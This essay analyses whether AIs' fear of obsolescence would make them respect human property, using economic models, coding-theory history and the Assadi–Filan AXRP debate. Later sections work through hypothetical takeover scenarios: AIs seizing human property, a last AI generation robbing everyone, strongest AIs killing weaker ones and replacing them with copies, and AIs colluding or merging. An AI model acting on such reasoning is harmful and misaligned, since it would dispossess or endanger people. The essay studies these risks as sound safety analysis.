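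Opus could be worth its price much sooner if it made fewer mistakes. It costs about 0.22 cents more per message than Flash-Lite. If it avoided one mistake in every 200 messages, it would be the better choice when correcting a mistake cost more than 45 cents. Flash-Lite might still be better for routine messages, but probably not for medical or legal ones.

Luna was a much more serious rival to Flash-Lite. Both models charge six times as much for output as for input, so Luna is cheaper at any message length if its input price is below Flash-Lite's $0.25. Luna cost four times as much as Flash-Lite at launch, but a cut three weeks later lowered its input price to $0.20, making it the cheaper model.

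Luna's new cost advantage is only $31 per million messages, though, and it disappears if Luna writes 26 more tokens per message than Flash-Lite, about a sentence or two of reasoning. Being more expensive for this one task also wouldn't make Flash-Lite obsolete.

A model can also stay in use after it has become obsolete. Emberson and Roodman's calculation assumes that customers always move to the cheapest suitable model, but real customers don't, partly because switching takes work. Anthropic advises customers to test their software thoroughly with a new model before the old one's retirement date. For a company that sorts a million messages a month, moving from Flash-Lite to Luna would save $372 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for a day of that testing.

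## Whether reaching the limits would end obsolescence

A company that won't change models to save $372 a year requires some minimum gain before it will switch. The argument that replacement must end works only if a similar minimum applies across the whole economy. Otherwise, companies could keep replacing models for ever-smaller gains as efficiency rises towards its ceiling.

### The smallest gain worth a replacement

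With a minimum, the number of generations still to come is at most:

generations = log(remaining gain) / log(1 + smallest gain)

The estimates for software and chip technology add up to 18 orders of magnitude, which is room for about 60 doublings. If each generation is 10% better than the last, there is room for about 435 generations, or about 4,200 if each is 1% better.

The minimum depends on money. Ignoring interest, a new model pays for itself if

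S × T × g/(1 + g) > K

where S is what customers spend each year on the work, T is how many years the new model stays the best, g is the gain in efficiency, and K is the cost of developing the model and switching to it. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year and K is $10 billion. If a better model will come along after a year, the gain has to be at least 11%. If the new model will stay the best for 20 years, 0.5% is enough.

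The smallest efficiency gain that justifies training a new model shrinks as progress slows, because each model has longer to earn back its cost, and as spending on AI grows. But it shouldn't shrink to zero, because training always takes some computation and the savings that could repay it are limited. At an interest rate of 5%, even a permanent saving is worth only 20 times its yearly value, and spending can't grow forever on finite resources. Replacing models for efficiency should therefore end, though perhaps after thousands of generations instead of hundreds.

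Better chips account for 6 of the 18 OOMs, but they don't necessarily make an AI obsolete, because an old model can usually run on new chips, as an old program can. If the old and new models run on the same hardware, only the 12 OOMs from software separate them, which is about 40 doublings or 290 successive 10% improvements.

### Social change and fashion

On AXRP, Assadi objected that productivity also rises through innovations that have no measurable physical efficiency. He thinks much of the difference between today's economy and the economy a century ago comes from social innovations, such as better ways of managing large corporations. These could continue after engineers had run out of improvements, and the best type of company would change with them. Even an AI that designed engines as efficient as physics allows might then fear becoming obsolete.

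Filan replied that someone would presumably build the optimally efficient AI at some point. Assadi said maybe not, because fashion might change at random. His example was Silly Bandz, animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were a craze when he was 12. Slap bracelets were a similar fad. If the AIs that are best at making one aren't the best at making the other, a different AI becomes the best each time tastes change.

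I think the point about management is the weaker of the two. People have learned a century of new management methods with much the same brains, and an AI that learns as well as possible should be able to learn new methods too. Social change makes an AI obsolete only if it favours a different kind of mind, not just new information.

Competition could keep making AIs obsolete even after they stop becoming more efficient. In rock-paper-scissors, no move is best. AIs that always play rock lose to AIs that always play paper, which lose to scissors, which lose to rock, and this cycle can go on forever without any player becoming more efficient. Some program is best against any given set of opponents, but the opponents keep changing. However, a player that picks each move at random with equal chances breaks even on average against everyone, so no counter-move can drive it out.

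Changes in fashion would probably make specialists obsolete more often than generalists. Suppose a general-purpose AI can run a bracelet factory for $10 million a year, while a specialist could do it for $5 million but costs $1 million to train. If bracelets stay in fashion for a year, the specialist saves $4 million after training costs and then becomes useless. If they stay in fashion for only a month, it would save about $400,000 in running costs, too little to justify training it. Changing fashions therefore cause turnover only if each lasts long enough for a specialist to recoup its training cost.

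Fashions can also return, so a specialist model's obsolescence can be temporary. If Silly Bandz become popular again, a developer who has kept the old specialist's weights can start running it again.

### What happened to codes near Shannon's limit

Communications engineers have already come very close to a theoretical limit. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry data reliably. Phones use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to each message so that the receiver can correct errors. For a given data rate, the best codes need barely more signal power than the minimum set by Shannon's limit.

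Convolutional codes, an older type, fall 2 to 3 decibels short of the limit, according to *An Overview of Low latency for Wireless Communications* (2021). That means they need about 60 to 100% more power. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (2001), Chung, Forney and colleagues found a code with a theoretical threshold within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or 0.1% more power. In simulations, a simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or 0.9% more power, with one bit in a million wrong, which left almost nothing to gain on this measure.

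But engineers went on replacing codes. 4G phones protected their data with turbo codes, which date from 1993. For 5G, the standards body 3GPP replaced them with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes for data and chose polar codes for control signals. *An Overview of Low latency for Wireless Communications* explains that turbo codes were becoming a bottleneck at 5G's speeds, while LDPC decoders can work more in parallel and need simpler hardware and less power.

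5G adopted LDPC codes, the family Chung and colleagues used to set their record, but largely for other reasons. *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025) lists high throughput, short delays, easy decoding and the ability to work at many rates. The simulated code that set the record needed blocks of ten million bits, and a phone can't wait for that many bits before it decodes a short message.

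Robert Gallager proposed LDPC codes in the early 1960s, but the hardware of the time couldn't run good decoders, and the codes got little attention until the 1990s. They then displaced a newer method, partly because hardware could now run those decoders.

5G's LDPC codes may be replaced next. They leave two groups of data bits out of the transmission, and the decoder has to work these out from the rest, which is a handicap when it has time for only a few rounds of correction. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) presents a design for 6G that leaves out only one group and needs 34.5% less computation at the same signal quality.

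These codes show that reaching a limit on one quantity doesn't end replacement while something else can still improve. Shannon's limit applies to how much data a signal can carry, not to how much work the decoder has to do. Similarly, new AI models could keep replacing old ones after chips reached the CMOS ceiling. But decoding must also require some minimum amount of work, so the example doesn't refute Filan's claim about a day when nobody can improve anything.

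The best code changed partly because people wanted different things from their phones, which gives some support to Assadi's point about changing demand. 5G had to be faster and more responsive than 4G, and engineers expect 6G to need much higher speeds again.

### Upgrading an old AI

Engineers might be able to upgrade old AIs instead of replacing them. Assadi raised this possibility on AXRP and asked why humans couldn't keep getting upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can record an AI's training data, inspect all of its artificial neurons and design it from the start with upgrades in mind, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded. Assadi answered that a digital emulation of a human brain, which Filan would count as human, should have similar advantages. Filan admitted that his argument was very speculative, since AI developers have so far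 mostly built bigger and more confusing systems.

Whether a change to an AI is an upgrade or a replacement depends partly on who keeps the property. A corporation can change all its staff, machines and products over a century and still own the same land. If the law treated AIs the same way, engineers could change all of an AI's weights while it kept its bank account. Efficiency would rise as fast as it would under replacement, but no owner would become obsolete.

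An employer has no reason to pay to upgrade an old AI if a new one is cheaper. But an AI with savings could pay for its own upgrade, so giving AIs property rights would make upgrades more likely. If upgrades were cheap, obsolescence could stop being a threat to AIs long before AI progress reached any physical limit.

This would be a problem for Assadi, whose case for property rights relies on that fear. He answers that humans could then upgrade too and stay useful, but that works only if both can afford to upgrade. He concedes that a big difference in cost might be a reason not to employ humans, but he doesn't think it would be enough reason to rob them.

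### Why the fear of obsolescence might protect humans

Assadi explains the fear with the example of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that people everywhere would realise they might be next and would stop working and investing.

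His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which included seizing industry and crops. On AXRP he said industrial output fell by 80% and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so the figures overstate the effect of the seizures.

Suppose the economy has A, B and C AIs, with A the weakest, and humans no longer do any useful work. The B and C AIs suggest taking the humans' property. The A AIs still have jobs, but they expect to become useless one day while still owning their savings. If they help establish that owners lose their property once they become useless, they will eventually be in the same position as the humans. Assadi adds that an AI that planned to work for a while and then retire would have the same reason to object, though he doesn't know whether any AI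 would want to retire.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income". The LessWrong reply *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's approach is meant to work even if nobody can build such an AI.

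Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but for a different reason. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, the two sides could make many small trades, and the value of future trade would outweigh the gain from attacking.

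This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might have something to sell for longer than many people expect, because of comparative advantage. If an AI's time is worth $1,000 an hour, it gains by paying a person to clean, even if it could clean faster itself. But if another copy of the AI costs only $5 an hour to run and cleans twice as fast as a person, nobody would pay a person more than $2.50 an hour. An outdated AI would face the same competition.

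Assadi's argument doesn't require humans to do any work, so the protection it describes could continue after trade in human labour had ended. This makes the argument more ambitious, but also much more dependent on AIs expecting to become obsolete.

### What the last generation has to fear

A post on LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, starts from a simple comparison. At first glance, robbing humans pays if the value of their property, minus the cost of stealing it, is more than the value of what they would produce with it. The post then adds that the robbers might be among the next victims. Putting the two together, seizure pays if

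V − C > H + p × L

where V is the value of the property, C is the cost of taking it, and H is what the AIs would otherwise gain from human production. L is what the AIs would lose if others robbed them later, and p is how much the seizure raises the chance of that happening.

Suppose humans own property worth 5 and produce nothing, and seizing that property would cost AIs 1, for a net gain of 4. If the AIs own property worth 100 and seizure carries a probability p of losing it all, they should hold back when p is above 4%. The more AIs own relative to humans, the lower the p needed to deter them.

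An AI that knows it belongs to the last generation has no successor to worry about. If nothing else threatens its property either, p is zero, and it gains by taking anything worth more than the cost of taking it. Earlier generations can foresee this, and their restraint can unravel too. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly ten generations:

1. The tenth has no successor, so it takes everything the humans and the older AIs own.
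2. The ninth expects to lose its property to the tenth however it behaves. Sparing humans won't help it, so p is zero for the ninth as well, and it takes what it can.
3. The eighth expects this of the ninth and reasons in the same way, and so on back to the first.

Game theorists call this backward induction. The same reasoning undermines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat a known number of times.

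The unravelling is much weaker if nobody knows when the series will end. Suppose an AI thinks a better generation might follow, and expects that generation to rob it only if it has robbed others. Then p is the chance of a successor. With the numbers above, a 4% chance of a successor is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

An AI could stay that unsure for a long time. Since nobody could test every possible program, the last generation might never be able to prove that it was the last. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a 17% chance of a successor within 20 years after a century without one. The chance falls to 4% only after about 480 years without one. But the rule assumes the AI knows nothing else about how close it is to the limits. A good theory of intelligence could resolve the uncertainty much sooner.

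If everyone agreed on a maximum number of generations, such as 435, the 435th would know it was the last, and the unravelling could start there. Uncertainty about the maximum helps prevent this only as long as each generation thinks another might follow.

Assadi's views about alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers want, make this gap more serious. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align and later ones to drift away from human values as developers copy and change them. Humans would then depend most on property rights when dealing with late generations, which have the least reason to fear obsolescence.

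Endless progress would preserve the motive for restraint, but it would also create more opportunities for an AI to seize property. Filan worried on AXRP that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that others would have less reason to hold back after one had. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another. If each generation had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one seizure would be 26% over 60 generations and 89% over 435.

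### Strikes, sabotage and copies

Assadi doesn't think the best AIs need to fear for their own property. They might also worry about how the AIs they employ or trade with would react. If the best AIs robbed humans, these weaker AIs might refuse to work, or demand higher wages because their savings were no longer safe.

Filan gives an example in which the strongest AIs, which can never become obsolete, make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40%, and humans do no work. The strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year. If fear makes the weaker AIs demand 10% more, the strongest have to pay an extra 4 a year. Seizing human property worth 50 that yields 5% a year would bring in only 2.5 a year, so it would lose money. Seizing property worth 100 at the same yield would bring in 5 and be profitable. A strike could therefore protect humans who own little, but not necessarily humans who own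 a lot.

Filan then pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. If a copy does twice as much work as a weaker AI, output from those computers rises from 40 to 80, and nobody has to pay the weaker AIs wages. Human conquerors have never had this option because, as Assadi and Filan agreed, conquering a territory doesn't let people copy themselves.

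Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that saw an attack coming could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan expected people to protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi thought the opposite had happened so far, since early computers were kept in locked rooms while he has dropped his laptop many times. Filan pointed out that Assadi's laptop isn't very important. They agreed that the question was open.

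Even if the threat of sabotage works, it mainly protects the weaker AIs. Humans own a lot of land, which they can't easily destroy, so they would still rely on the weaker AIs to strike on their behalf.

Assadi also argued that the economy might always need small models for simple, repetitive work. If so, killing the existing ones would achieve little, because the strongest AIs would have to build replacements. Filan accepted that tiny models would be useful for some jobs. But the strongest AIs could still keep the savings of the models they killed, so the need for small models would remove only part of the temptation to kill them.

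The 60% in Filan's example is also worrying because it is a majority. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, law works because a large majority commits itself to helping whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority in secret and risks punishment for trying. An agent with more power than the rest of the world combined doesn't need to recruit anyone. If power matches share of the workforce, the strongest AIs would already have that much power, provided they can act together.

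The post also warns against clear boundaries between groups. People who rob a group with a clear boundary can tell themselves it was a special case, so the robbery threatens fewer of them. A boundary between AIs that can still become obsolete and AIs that can't would be unusually clear. It would be less clear if different tasks had different best programs, because some AIs might then be unbeatable at one job and outdated at the rest.

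### Whether AIs would have one law for themselves and another for humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposing case in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that a society of competing AIs will exist. One AI might gain control of the world through a breakthrough, or several might merge or build a joint successor.

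Assadi agrees that property rights would offer little protection against a single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else. This is a major reason he puts the risk of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. An AI that outgrew everyone else would have no rivals, whether or not it had reached a physical limit.

But Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would also be in danger from many AIs that did respect one another's property. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. AIs could likewise take human property without other AIs concluding that their own was at risk. They compare human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. That arrangement clearly won't last, though nobody can predict when the humans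 there will take over.

The disagreement is largely about what AIs would conclude if humans were robbed of their property. If they concluded that useless owners lose their property, every AI that might become obsolete would have a reason to object. They would have no such reason if they concluded that only humans lose their property. Robbing humans is consistent with either rule, so an AI would have to guess which one the robbers were following.

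Assadi thinks differences in ability aren't enough to put humans in the position of hens. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property, because both belong to the same legal system. Animals have never belonged to one, and people can't explain a trade to an ant. This is a reasonable reply to the comparison with hens, but the ice cream seller is also protected by courts and police that Amazon can't overpower.

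Filan raised a similar objection using the example of pigs. If people feared setting a bad example for future AIs, they would stop killing pigs, but mostly they haven't. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, while AIs will know from the start that other AIs will come after them. That answer works for any generation of AIs except one that believes it is the last.

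AIs might not have to guess one another's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. Assadi doubts that this would work perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. While progress continues, AIs also can't inspect the minds of later generations, because nobody has built them yet.

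Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could jointly oversee the construction of a new AI that they all trust. If each generation could build a successor certain to respect its property, none would have much to fear from becoming obsolete. Humans would need the same assurance, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that people could tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.
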